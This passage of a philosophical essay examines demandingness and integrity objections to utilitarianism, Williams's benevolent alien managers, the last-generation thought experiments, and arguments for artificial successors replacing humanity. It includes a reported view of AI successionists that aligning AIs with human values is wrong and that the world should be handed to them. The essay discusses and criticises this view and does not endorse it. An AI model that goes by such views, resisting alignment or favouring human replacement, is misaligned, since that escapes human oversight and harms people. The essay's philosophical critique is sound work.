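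The second step works only if Helen cares about being decent, as most people do. It would not persuade a painter who knew he was treating his family badly and went on painting. The third step is hard for Williams to resist, because he never denied that people have to help in an emergency. He tied this obligation to how immediate the emergency is, but accepted in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that we may have to rethink what counts as immediate in the modern world. Helen, for example, can read about an epidemic on her phone in the interval and send money before the second half.

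Ashford also thought utilitarianism had the strength of making clear how far our integrity is now compromised. Other theories recognize serious obligations to people in need but have trouble explaining why those obligations stop before they interfere with our own lives. The difficulty of choosing a value for M illustrates her point, since telling a child's parents that Helen would otherwise have to stop playing is a weak justification for setting it high.

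She thought it was practically possible to bring about a world in which utilitarian obligations would not seriously conflict with people's projects. A utilitarian would ask much less of Helen if other people gave more. If a thousand people together could save the twenty children for the price of a few concert tickets each, nobody would have to leave a quartet to do it.

Liam Murphy proposes that Helen may already act as though she lived in that world. On his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, each person has to do only what their share would be if everyone did theirs. This answers part of Williams's complaint, since other people's selfishness would no longer determine what Helen must do with her life. But if you and a stranger could save someone for $10 each and the stranger walks off, Murphy's view would give you no duty to spend the other $10, and most people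 would think you should.

### Thomas on rescue and duties to humanity

Alan Thomas answered Ashford in *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*. He agreed that we have positive obligations to humanity in general, but denied that we can work out how demanding they are by comparing them with an obligation to rescue a particular person in front of us. If he is right, Ashford can't assume that we owe the world's poor what we would owe someone drowning in a nearby pond.

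An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him. You are on your way to make a donation that can't wait and will save two lives, when you see a child drowning. If rescuing the child were just another way of helping people, you ought to walk past and save the two. But many people think you should stop. They seem to think you owe the child something different from what you owe people in general.

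Thomas's reply rests on his account of moral reasons as "reasonably partial". Thomas (2005), in *Reasonable Partiality and the Agent's Point of View*, held that a person can value something she is attached to because she recognizes the value of that attachment. Helen need not think that her quartet is more important than anybody else's. Her virtues keep this partiality within reason. A fair-minded cellist may give up her weekends to coach a favourite pupil, but she won't rig a competition for him. On this view, Helen doesn't start with an impartial total and then adjust it in her own favour, so her project never has to be given a weight in a sum.

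This fits what Williams wanted better than a multiplier does, but it doesn't tell Helen how much to give. Obligations to humanity could differ from obligations of rescue and still be demanding. The distinction may not reduce her obligations either, since a nurse who lives beside a refugee camp can face immediate emergencies every day. Thomas's account also leaves open, probably rightly, the possibility that a just and generous person who thought hard about child mortality might conclude that she could not go on living as she had.

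### Giving up a great deal without being alienated

Suppose Helen does reach that conclusion. She visits a children's hospital, can't put it out of her mind, and takes the insurance job. She loses 10 units and misses the quartet for the rest of her life. This is a large moral sacrifice, but it doesn't alienate her from what she does, because she is acting on one of her own convictions and nobody has required her to regard her music as a replaceable source of satisfaction.

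Theories that aren't based on maximizing well-being can also be demanding. Most people think you must die rather than save yourself by killing an innocent person. W. D. Ross, who believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, also held that we must do as much good as we can whenever those duties allow it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, his view could require nearly as much of Helen as utilitarianism would.

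George's case is the reverse. If the salary benefits him enough, taking the job is no sacrifice, but it still alienates him from his convictions. This contrast supports Marshall's reading of the objection.

The two complaints also have different weaknesses. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel argued that the complaint about demands depends on conclusions that only an opponent of consequentialism would already accept. Helen loses her music if she leaves the quartet, and twenty children die if she stays. We can say that only leaving asks too much if we already think that what morality requires Helen to give up matters more than what it allows the children to suffer. This is a problem for Scheffler, whose prerogative gives Helen's losses extra weight, but less of a problem for George, who isn't asking anyone to count his losses for more.

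Ashford's argument likewise works best against the complaint about demands. It gives Helen good reason to doubt that she can keep both her present life and her good opinion of herself. But Nora did not live in an emergency, and a utilitarian still told her to leave the dictionary. In a world without poverty, Helen might never have to give up the quartet, but if she were a strict utilitarian, she would play in it because nothing else she could do would produce more total utility.

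## Williams's aliens: human beings asked to make way for better judges

George, Nora and Helen each face a demand to give up something for the sake of other people. Late in his life, Williams imagined the whole human race facing such a demand. The case comes at the end of *The Human Prejudice*, a posthumously published essay in which he defended the ordinary belief that it matters morally whether a creature is human.

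### Important to whom?

For centuries, European thinkers assumed that human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers celebrated man as the most perfect of creatures, while Martin Luther thought him hideously fallen, but both views assumed that God was watching. Williams found a trace of the same assumption in Bertrand Russell's laments about how tiny and short-lived we are. People who feel crushed by the size of the universe think that we have failed a test of cosmic significance, but Williams thought there was no such test. The only point of view we have is our own, and from it human beings matter a great deal.

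People who put human beings first need only think that human beings are "more important to us", not that they are more important to the universe. In Williams's example, if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking anything else about them.

Peter Singer regards a preference for our own species as a prejudice, speciesism, comparable to racism and sexism. He thinks killing a human being is usually worse than killing another animal because most human beings are persons, beings aware of themselves as existing over time. We would have to apply this test to each individual, and a newborn baby would fail it. Williams asked why self-awareness should count as a reason if being human does not. We value self-awareness, but we also value human beings. And to say that the world is simply better for containing self-aware creatures is to appeal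 to cosmic importance again.

Singer's own answer is that persons can suffer in special ways, and that suffering is what ultimately matters, wherever it occurs. Utilitarians sometimes explain this with an Ideal Observer, an imaginary being much like Hare's World Agent, who knows about all suffering and takes it all equally seriously. Williams asked what it would be like to feel every creature's pain at once, even for a few seconds. He thought it would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who let the experience guide him would annihilate the planet if he could.

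Singer protested that he had never been a negative utilitarian, someone who wants to minimize suffering and gives no weight to happiness. In a passage quoted in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), Singer says that if the observer also considered our pleasures, only an extreme pessimist would expect it to want the planet destroyed. Grau defends Williams by comparing the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. Grau thinks the pleasures would be little consolation to anyone at all like us.

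That may be true of anyone who had to feel everything at once, but a utilitarian can take everyone's pain into account without feeling it, as a hospital manager does when she decides how many beds each ward should have. According to The New York Review of Books, Singer uses the universe's "point of view" as a metaphor for the human capacity for impartial concern. Williams agreed that we have sympathies that reach beyond our own species, and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways we treat animals. But if impartial concern and loyalty to human beings are both human attitudes, neither is the point of view of the universe, and we have to decide what to do when they conflict.

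### Collaborators and resisters

Williams considered several kinds of alien visitor. If they come to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, we defend ourselves, and if they want to eat us, it would be crazy to debate whether they have the right. A harder case is aliens who are kind but unforgettably disgusting and who would like to live quite closely with us.

The most important visitors in the essay are the managers. They are reasonable, benevolent and moderately good-looking, and they have run peaceful societies much more successfully than we have. They have learned that too much cultural independence, or too much pride in one's species, leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Nora, for example, might wake up with no particular interest in her language.

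Williams expected human beings to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. They would be joining the aliens on principle, not because resistance was hopeless. Their reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. The correct moral principles are ones that any rational being could share, and they take priority over the local attachments of any species.
2. The aliens share these principles and know more than we do about what makes a society stable and just.
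3. They judge that our prejudices cause instability and injustice, so we should let them remove the prejudices.
4. Suppose they then discover that our prejudices can't be reformed, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone.
5. By the same reasoning, we should let them remove us.

Williams did not say that informed and benevolent aliens would reach the conclusion in step 4, or that the collaborators would have to agree with it. But if the collaborators were reluctant, he did not see how they could be sure their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. At this point, he wrote, only one question seems to be left: "Which side are you on?"

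The aliens are asking humanity to do what the utilitarian asked of Nora: to step aside because something else comes out better in a calculation. They have already counted our interests, so we can't complain that they forgot us. If we protest that this is who we are, they can treat the protest as a symptom of the bias they want to correct. Williams returned to the idea of a person as a channel, describing an "itinerant welfare-worker" who has a bad line to the Ideal Observer and goes about turning the taps of benevolence on and off.

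But Williams's 1973 argument concerned one person's projects, and projects don't explain why everyone should resist the aliens. Ruth, who has devoted her life to making people better off, could collaborate without losing her integrity if she thought the aliens were right. A man who has lost all interest in his life has no project for them to interrupt, yet he is as human as anyone else. The resisters therefore appeal instead to what Williams called loyalty to, or identity with, one's species. He thought we already rely on this idea whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We don't usually have to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

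It is unclear how much of our horror at the aliens' plan comes from loyalty to humanity. We would also object if they were going to remove an intelligent species on some distant planet, although we owe that species no loyalty. Humanity is in the position of the minority whom the prejudiced majority wanted to be rid of, although the aliens behave better than that majority and we are more harmful than that minority. Someone who believes that it is wrong to kill people for the general good can resist on that ground, a principle any rational being could share. Williams said that universal principles would not necessarily favour the collaborators, and might recommend only that we and the aliens leave each other alone. Step 5 is therefore a serious problem for utilitarians, but other believers in universal principles can reject it without mentioning the human species.

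### Singer and Savulescu on which side to take

Singer's answer to Williams's question, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing human beings. But if there really were none, he would reject the instinct to stand by his species, as he would reject "my tribe, right or wrong".

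Singer's position is consistent, and Grau admires its candour. But it settles the matter only for people who already agree that loyalty has no part in what is right. Someone who resists the aliens also thinks he is on the right side, and he would say that Singer has left out loyalty, which is part of what makes it right.

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, replied to Williams in a chapter about what we would owe to human beings whom technology had made far more capable than us. As Grau reports, Savulescu thinks that what matters is being a person, and at one point he treats this as a matter of degree, so that smarter people have more of a right to live. He concludes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Proposals for AI successors draw on the same idea. Yet he allows us to resist aliens who come to kill us, arguing that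 self-interest can give people reason to act against their moral duty, as it might give a soldier reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since deserters usually admit that they are not morally justified, and Williams had asked whether the resisters could be.

### Is it like racism?

Williams thought that the human prejudice, if it is one, has a different structure from racism and sexism. Few racists have treated "he's black" as a complete reason for anything. They discriminated without explanation for as long as they could, and when they had to explain themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or morals of the people they mistreated. But "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. People could add that human beings have languages and literatures, but Williams could not see what this had to do with eating other animals and not each other.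 Nor would it help to say that remarkable creatures deserve to flourish, since insects are remarkable too.

Savulescu replied that racists offered further reasons only by an accident of history. A racist could say "he's white" and leave it at that, and his view would be no better. Grau answered that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one. But deep attitudes can be bad, and Williams conceded that the difference in structure doesn't necessarily show that our preference for humans is not a prejudice.

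Williams had a better argument, that other animals can't ask us for a justification. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they could join the discussion. With animals, that is the only question to ask. This difference is real, but it doesn't apply to the aliens, who can ask why being human should count for so much. Williams agreed that anyone who saw them only as creatures for us to treat well or badly would be making a serious mistake. So he couldn't use this argument in the case where he relied most on loyalty to the species.

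*Slandering Speciesism* distinguishes speciesism from racism in a way that would still hold if the aliens arrived. People have thought that being human is enough to give someone our moral status, but nobody has thought it necessary. Audiences readily regard the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina as moral equals, whereas racists have typically denied equal status to people outside their own race.

Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, since biologists define it by chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon, and thinks we would hardly mind. Grau agrees, but concludes that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. This protects Williams from the charge of caring about chromosomes, but it makes the boundary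 of the group less definite, because if sharing our lives can make a silicon neighbour one of us, it might eventually do the same for an alien we had come to like.

Jeff McMahan doubts that any version of the idea can support a higher moral status. In *Animal Ethics* (2000), he argues that even if all human beings shared a distinctive bodily form, it could hardly be what distinguishes us morally from animals. He allows that biological kinship might have some significance of its own, but no more than the similar relation of belonging to the same race. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he judges that partiality for our species has done far more harm than good. It benefits a fairly small number of human beings with severe cognitive disabilities, while the accompanying indifference to animals lets people kill and hurt them on an enormous scale.

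Williams could accept much of this last point, since he did not think loyalty excused cruelty. He compared the resisters to a people such as the Basques defending its identity against a more powerful group, and he knew that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties. He also noticed that critically minded people tend to approve of these loyalties in subordinate groups and disapprove of them in dominant ones, though he did not try to explain why. One likely reason is that a subordinate group often asks only to be left alone. The prejudiced majority and Anton were also loyal to their own people, but they used that loyalty to justify what they did to others. Resisters who merely refuse to let the aliens manage or kill them are not using loyalty in that way. If they began killing harmless alien settlers for not being human, the comparison with racism would be fair.

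### A limited partiality for humanity

Savulescu later helped to develop a more modest version of the view he had attacked. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) begin by changing who is in the burning building. If one room contains a permanently unconscious human being and another contains a kindly alien who is a person, they think we must save the alien. They infer that when Williams's example moves us, it is mainly because we assume that the human beings inside are persons. But if one room contains a human person and the other an alien person, it seems permissible to save the human, and personhood can't explain this because both have it.

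Their explanation is the kind of partiality that lets someone save her drowning brother instead of two strangers. But nobody may save one stranger instead of two because the one is of her own race, so they need a way to tell good partiality from bad. In a fuller paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, they borrow a test from Thomas Hurka, who asks whether the members of a group share a history and whether that history has produced anything good. Former SS soldiers share a history, but it gives them no claim to special loyalty because it is evil. An exact replica of a man's wife would have all her good qualities but no shared history with him. Humanity meets both conditions, because human beings developed together the capacities that make them persons and have produced science, art and a good deal of welfare.

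The test may allow more kinds of partiality than intended. An ethnic group can have a long shared history and fine songs, so its members would seem entitled to some partiality towards one another. Williams would probably not have minded, but this means the test doesn't separate loyalty to humanity from ethnic loyalty as sharply as one might hope.

The authors describe a weaker and a stronger form of partiality for humanity. The weaker form only breaks ties, after we have given every person, human or not, the consideration that persons are owed. If there were one human being in the first room and two aliens in the second, we would have to save the aliens. Under the stronger form, we could save humanity rather than an alien civilization of greater value, "at least up to a point", though the authors don't say where that point is. If we could count each human life twice, for example, eight billion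 human beings could come before a civilization of up to sixteen billion equally valuable lives. But a particular number is as hard to justify here as it was for Scheffler's multiplier.

Neither form helps the resisters much against Williams's managers. The managers don't need rescuing, and they say that removing us will spare other persons great injustice. If the claims of persons come before partiality, the resisters can't answer that they prefer human beings. They would have to answer that human beings are persons too and that it is wrong to kill persons for such a purpose, which is a good answer but doesn't depend on loyalty.

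Partiality can justify more when nobody's life is at stake. The authors were mainly interested in human enhancement, where the choice is often what sort of beings to create. A being that never exists is not harmed, so refusing to create superior "post-humans" does not wrong them. The authors think partiality can give us a reason not to replace ourselves in this case, even if the replacement would be better from an impartial standpoint. It gives no reason to refuse longer lives, which would preserve abilities that people lose as they age. The need to make people morally better could outweigh partiality if small groups became able to destroy everyone with biological weapons.

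Even a complete change in human nature would be compatible with this partiality if it came gradually enough. A woman of eighty may remember little of being eight, but a chain of overlapping memories and intentions connects her to the child. A species could likewise change beyond recognition while each generation remained close to the one before. The aliens could therefore remove our peculiarities over a thousand years without any generation facing the sudden break that partiality lets it resist. Those who still resisted would have to object that the aliens, not human beings, had chosen where the changes would lead.

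## The last generation: projects that need someone to continue them

Williams's aliens put everybody's projects at risk by threatening everybody. But many projects depend on people who have not been born yet, so they would be at risk even if nobody alive were harmed. The speakers of Nora's language are elderly, so she is compiling her dictionary largely for future readers. If there were going to be none, she might wonder why she was still working on it.

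In his two lectures titled *The Afterlife*, later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) used two imaginary disasters to show how much we rely on future people. He meant by "the afterlife" only that other human beings will go on living after we die.

### Doomsday and infertility

In the doomsday case, you will live a life of normal length, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. The infertility case comes from a novel by P. D. James in which no baby has been born anywhere for more than twenty-five years. Everyone will live as long as they would have anyway, but they will be the last people. Because nobody dies early, any dismay we feel at this prospect can't be grief for the people we love.

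Scheffler thought that hardly anyone would be indifferent to either disaster. Nor would many people start by adding up the love and happiness that would be lost and subtracting the torture and misery that would be prevented. He took this as a sign that we care about more than getting the best total outcome. (A utilitarian could reply that people simply assume the total would be positive.)

Scheffler then asked which activities would still seem worth doing. The most vulnerable are those that may not succeed for a long time and those whose value lies in benefiting many people over many years. Cancer research and much political reform are vulnerable in both ways. People who work to keep a tradition or a nation going would know they were bound to fail. Artists and scholars, who often have a future audience in mind, might lose heart too. James imagined that even food, music and sex would lose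 their appeal. Scheffler found this plausible, since we may think of a good life as one in a chain of generations, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Some things would matter as much as ever. People in severe pain would still want it to stop. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance, although friends who had lost their other interests might have less to share. Scheffler wasn't sure that people in an infertile world would still want to play games. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square has no importance outside the game that the end of humanity could take away, but he suspected that we enjoy pretending that things matter because so many other things really do.

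A cancer researcher can work cheerfully although she expects to die before anyone finds a cure. Knowing that there will be no future patients would discourage her far more than knowing that she will die. Similarly, everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and no government treats this as an emergency. Yet we would regard the infertility case as a catastrophe, although it adds no deaths and only prevents births. Scheffler thought that the prospect would be just as terrible if robots nursed the last people in comfort, which suggests that our reaction isn't just a selfish fear of having nobody to look after us in old age.

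In the infertile world, many people could lose most of their projects at once, and with them their reason to go on living, without anyone asking them to set those projects aside.

### Would people be right to lose heart?

So far this is a prediction about how people would feel, and Scheffler knew that nobody could check it. He also distinguished it from the claim that their activities really would be worth less. If a drug could make people believe, falsely, that humanity had a future, few would expect it to make cancer research worthwhile again. They seem to think the value of the research depends on whether there will actually be future patients. They could be mistaken about this kind of dependence in some cases, but hardly in the case of cancer research. Scheffler was less sure whether a historian who lost interest in Bulgarian military history would be mistaken.

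In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman thinks the last generation would often have no good reason to despair. His example is Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. If Alice learns halfway through that humanity has become infertile, the same people will still see her sculpture and enjoy it just as much. Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to find the work less worthwhile because nobody will carry on the tradition of sculpture.

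This seems right. Alice does need a tradition, but the part she needs is already in the past. Helen's concerts are like the sculpture, since the quartet plays for the audience that is there that night. Her recording of the Bach suites would lose more of its point, and so would coaching a pupil who might have taught others.

Timmerman also argues that the damage would be narrower than Scheffler suggests, because most jobs mainly benefit people who are already alive. People who lost their projects could find others. There would be more work for therapists, and many poor people would still need help. A cancer researcher who turned to fighting poverty might have a life at least as valuable as the one she had expected. But some work for the living would also disappear. A primary school would run out of pupils within about a dozen years of the last birth, and Timmerman himself includes teachers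 and paediatricians among the people who would suffer.

Timmerman thinks regret can be appropriate even when someone finds a good substitute for what they lost. A family might prepare for years to visit the Louvre, only for it to burn down the night before. Even if they end up having a better holiday than the one they had planned, they are still right to be sorry. He thinks there is more reason for regret when the thing lost was central to who someone was.

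A holiday is easier to replace than a life's work. If someone told Nora that distributing malaria nets would be worth as much as the dictionary, she could answer, as Williams might have, that she had never wanted the dictionary because of how much value it had. But Timmerman's advice is easier to accept than the utilitarian's, which was to leave a project that still made sense. In the infertile world her project has lost most of its readers, and Timmerman is suggesting what she might do next.

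Humanity will die out eventually anyway, and it may seem odd that this doesn't already discourage us. Scheffler mentions the boy in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding. Scheffler's explanation is that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects more sharply that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation needs the next to give its life meaning and the last generation has no successor. This would be a serious problem if everything we did got all its value from our successors, but a nurse in the last generation would still relieve her patients' pain, and the last readers of Nora's dictionary would still read it.

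### Would artificial offspring do?

Robots that merely nursed the last generation would leave its projects without a future. Robots that took up those projects might not. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, builds on Scheffler's lectures to argue that we have reason to make such beings:

1. The lives that continue after ours are an important source of meaning in our own.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that we will keep what gives our lives meaning.
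3. Artificial offspring would be more likely than biological children to provide a suitable continuation.
4. So we have reason to create them.

Danaher has in mind beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. They would perceive the world much as we do and share many of our values, but they would not catch our diseases and could survive long journeys to other planets. He does not claim that creating them is an overriding duty. He also allows for humans to keep having children alongside them, so his position is less radical than the case for replacing humanity.

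The argument depends on the claim that our successors don't have to be human. Danaher points out that the infertility case disturbs us even when we set aside our own families, and concludes that we want there to be lives like ours, whatever their genes. This doesn't follow, because someone can care about the survival of human beings without caring whether they are his descendants. Scheffler considered a new species of nonhuman persons that suddenly appeared as we died out. He thought they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but doubted that they would seem as good to us as the survival of our own kind. Artificial offspring would do better by his standard than this new species, since we would have made them and perhaps taught them.

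Danaher also varies the doomsday case by making the next generation entirely artificial beings, whom a disaster will destroy thirty days after your death. He expects us to feel a similar despair, and infers that we could be equally invested in their future. The new case suggests that we could come to care about artificial successors, but it doesn't show whether we would mind their replacing human beings. A widower could be heartbroken to lose his second wife without thinking that she had replaced his first. To find out whether we would mind, we would have to compare a future with artificial successors to one with human beings.

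It also matters what these successors would do with what we leave them. Suppose they flourish but never open an archive. Ruth, who wants well-being for whoever can have it, might be content with that, but the outcome for Nora's dictionary would be no better than if the asteroid had struck. Suppose instead that they understand everything in the archive but have no interest in it. Nora might take some comfort in that, because one of them could become interested later. She would prefer successors who enjoy the poems and argue about the etymologies. Danaher's proposal comes closest to this. He wants beings who care about the same sorts of things as we do, so he thinks their abilities should be no more than slightly beyond the normal human range.

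Some projects would not survive even if artificial offspring cared about them. A cure for cancer is useful only to creatures that can get cancer, so the sturdiness that makes artificial offspring appealing would also make that research pointless. Danaher's own examples, such as pursuing knowledge and creating art, depend less on having a human body.

We could also ask those who continue a project to care too much about it. If engineers built beings who would love Nora's dictionary whatever they learned about it, we could learn nothing about the dictionary from their devotion. Nora would probably prefer a reader who found her mistakes and might put the book down. Scheffler observed that we want human beings to survive even though we know their values will change, partly in ways we would not welcome.

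Artificial beings could really enjoy the poems only if they could be conscious. Danaher replies that we can only infer consciousness from behaviour, in our children as much as in machines. But we also know that our children have brains like ours. If the inference were wrong for machines, the poems would have no audience.

### Can humanity have a project?

Danaher writes that people alive now could benefit from the prospect of artificial offspring without ever seeing them, as long as "humanity as a whole is committed to a project of creating such beings". But Williams wrote about the commitments of individuals, and it is not obvious what it would mean for humanity to have a commitment, let alone a ground project that gave it a reason to go on.

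Millions of people want an end to cancer, and for some of them this is a ground project. Humanity doesn't have to be a further being that wants it too. People can even act together without forming a group agent. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes strangers on a beach who make a human chain to save a drowning child. If we ask what the group would have done with a life raft, we can only guess what the individuals would have worked out between them, because the group has no way of making plans.

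A company, a church or a club can be an agent. On the account that Pettit developed with Christian List, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes, an agent needs beliefs, desires or preferences, and the capacity to act on them. Pettit explains that a group can meet these conditions when its members go along with a voice that they treat as speaking for the group, whether it belongs to a leader or comes out of a procedure. This voice sets the group's aims, adjusts its plans when circumstances change, and allows it to make and keep promises.

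Suppose Nora's friends set up a society to finish the dictionary. It can hire an editor, sign a contract with a publisher and continue the work after Nora dies. The society exists only to finish the dictionary, which is as close as a group gets to having a ground project. Still, the members can dissolve the society once the dictionary is published, without anyone dying.

Members need not share their group's aims. Pettit requires only that they knowingly play their parts, and some may do so because they would otherwise starve. If George had taken the job, he would have belonged to a laboratory committed to developing weapons he hated. A group's commitment can therefore make its members lose their integrity, just as a utilitarian calculation can.

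Humanity does not meet these conditions. If a United Nations official announced that humanity had decided to create artificial offspring, most people would not take this as settling anything, and there would be no fact about what humanity would do if the plan turned out to be dangerous. A vote of everyone on earth would not be enough either. Suppose the voters fall into three equal groups:

| | We should create artificial offspring | Any such beings should have equal rights | We should create them and give them equal rights |
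|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | No | No |
| Second group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third group | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every voter is consistent, but the majority accepts two statements and rejects their combination. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A club could notice the inconsistency, discuss it and change one of its answers. Humanity has no procedure for doing that, so the vote would leave it without a coherent aim.

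A world government could provide such a procedure. But the project would then belong to an organized group of people living at the time, some of whom might belong to the group only because they had no alternative. Humanity, if we mean something that lasts for many generations, also includes the dead and the unborn, who can't go along with anything. Scheffler uses "humanity itself as an ongoing historical project" to describe the background against which individuals find things worth doing. Nora's language is similar. Thousands of speakers made it over hundreds of years, and nobody was ever in charge of it.

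Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, suggests that extinction would be regrettable because humanity still has important work to do, including in science. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, explains that on this view human history can have a meaning of its own, beyond the sum of the meaning in individual lives. Masny argues that if this meaning resembles the meaning of an individual life, it gives us substantially different reasons to prevent extinction from the ones Knutzen discusses.

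Knutzen's claim that an interrupted history is worse than a completed one could be true whether or not humanity is an agent. We can regret that a cathedral was left half built even if the masons who began it never expected to see it finished. But a ground project has to belong to a particular person, because it gives that person a reason to go on living. Someone who says that humanity's project is to settle other planets, or to produce its own successors, is usually describing a project of his own that he would like the rest of us to join. People who decline betray no commitment of their own.

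The philosopher Toby Handfield also argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of the people in the last few generations. Impartial reasons may favour survival for now, but he expects them eventually to favour letting the species end. Our descendants would then face a conflict, possibly a tragic one, between an impartial duty to end humanity and what they owed to the people and projects they cared about.

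## Humanity asked to give way to AI successors

Handfield expected the impartial case for ending humanity to arise eventually. The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks it could arise by the end of this century, if people learn to build artificial minds. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that we should then arrange our own extinction, so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources. He concludes that a utopia may be possible if we have "the grace to step out of the way". This is very close to the demand Williams called absurd, that a person should just step aside from the project his life is built around.

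### Shiller's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped human beings to survive, not to be happy, so we grow old, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly.
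3. Artificial beings could therefore have much better lives than ours.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would do more good if we spent them on these beings than if we spent them on more humans.
5. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be comparatively low.
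7. Once such beings are possible, we should therefore let them replace us.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He doesn't say whether we would be obligated to do this. He says it would be "the good and decent thing", but that a right to reproductive autonomy might still allow people to have human children.

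Shiller defends the fifth premise with the example of global warming. It would be wrong to get rich by leaving our descendants a much hotter world. But our decision will affect who is born, so the people who suffer from the heat will owe their existence to it. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Shiller infers that it is wrong to choose a future with less well-being over one with more, and that we have a similar reason to choose a better future when we can. He adds that most large policies both help and harm the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

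A less demanding principle could explain why causing global warming is wrong. Perhaps we owe a decent life to whoever comes after us, but don't have to ensure that they are the happiest possible beings. A couple who can provide a good home do nothing wrong by having a child, even if a clinic could have supplied a happier one. Shiller would find more support among people who accept Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child with the best expected life. Shiller thinks this principle already seems to imply that we should have artificial children.

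Suppose, using invented figures, that the resources for one human life, worth 60 units, could support five artificial lives worth 90 units each. Every human birth would then produce 390 fewer units than the alternative. Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a mind, but on these figures replacement has the better expected result if there is more than about a 13 per cent chance that the machines feel anything. A cautious utilitarian would still wait and try to find out, since a mistake would be permanent, but this would only postpone the demand that humanity give way.

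Some people think that struggle and failure make human lives better than perfect ones. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever amount of struggle was best for them, including gambling problems and bad luck in love, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount. Others hope that medicine will perfect humans. Shiller expects building new minds to be easier than repairing ours, and adds that improved humans would still need a lot of farmland. Some also value the variety that humans add to the world. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

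In each of these replies, Shiller identifies the good that human beings do and then finds another way to get it. The same reasoning would replace Nora's dictionary with bookkeeping lessons, and she never denied that the lessons could produce as much satisfaction.

### Who wants successors

People who welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity are now often called AI successionists. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines them as people who believe that AI is "our rightful heir". On her account, they think that AIs could become our moral superiors, that it is wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values, and that we should hand over the world to them even if we go extinct. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for resisting a future run by digital minds.

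In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards, but according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many people took him to mean that AI should replace our species.

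*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) describes the succession movement as growing but still small. Shapiro, who no longer believes in succession, discusses one advocate, Dan Faggella, who thinks we have a duty to create a superior species and then make way for it. Faggella bases this duty on "potentia", which Shapiro understands as something like the spark of life. Since potentia is not well-being, Faggella's argument isn't utilitarian, but like a utilitarian he asks people to give way to something of greater value.

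It is hard to tell how many people in the AI industry agree. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls such people the "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline is stronger than the article, which describes some industry figures as fairly relaxed about the possibility that machines will replace us. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why the idea might appeal to them. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the arguments that it is dangerous, and nearly everyone wants to see themselves as the hero. Believing that the machines will be worthy heirs lets them go on building with a clear conscience. This motive may explain the belief without showing that it is false.

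Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it hides a larger group of people who want "posthumans" to take over from our species but want to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. The investor Peter Thiel may be one of them. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which Thiel hesitated for a long time when asked whether the human race should survive. He eventually said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

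Torres has reason to consider both groups a threat to the species, but their plans would affect a person's projects differently. A mathematician who uploads her mind to work on a proof for another thousand years is pursuing her project, whereas Shiller would have her give way to a successor. But if she could change her heart as easily as Thiel hopes, she might lose her interest in mathematics once uploaded.

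### Handing over, dying out and being killed

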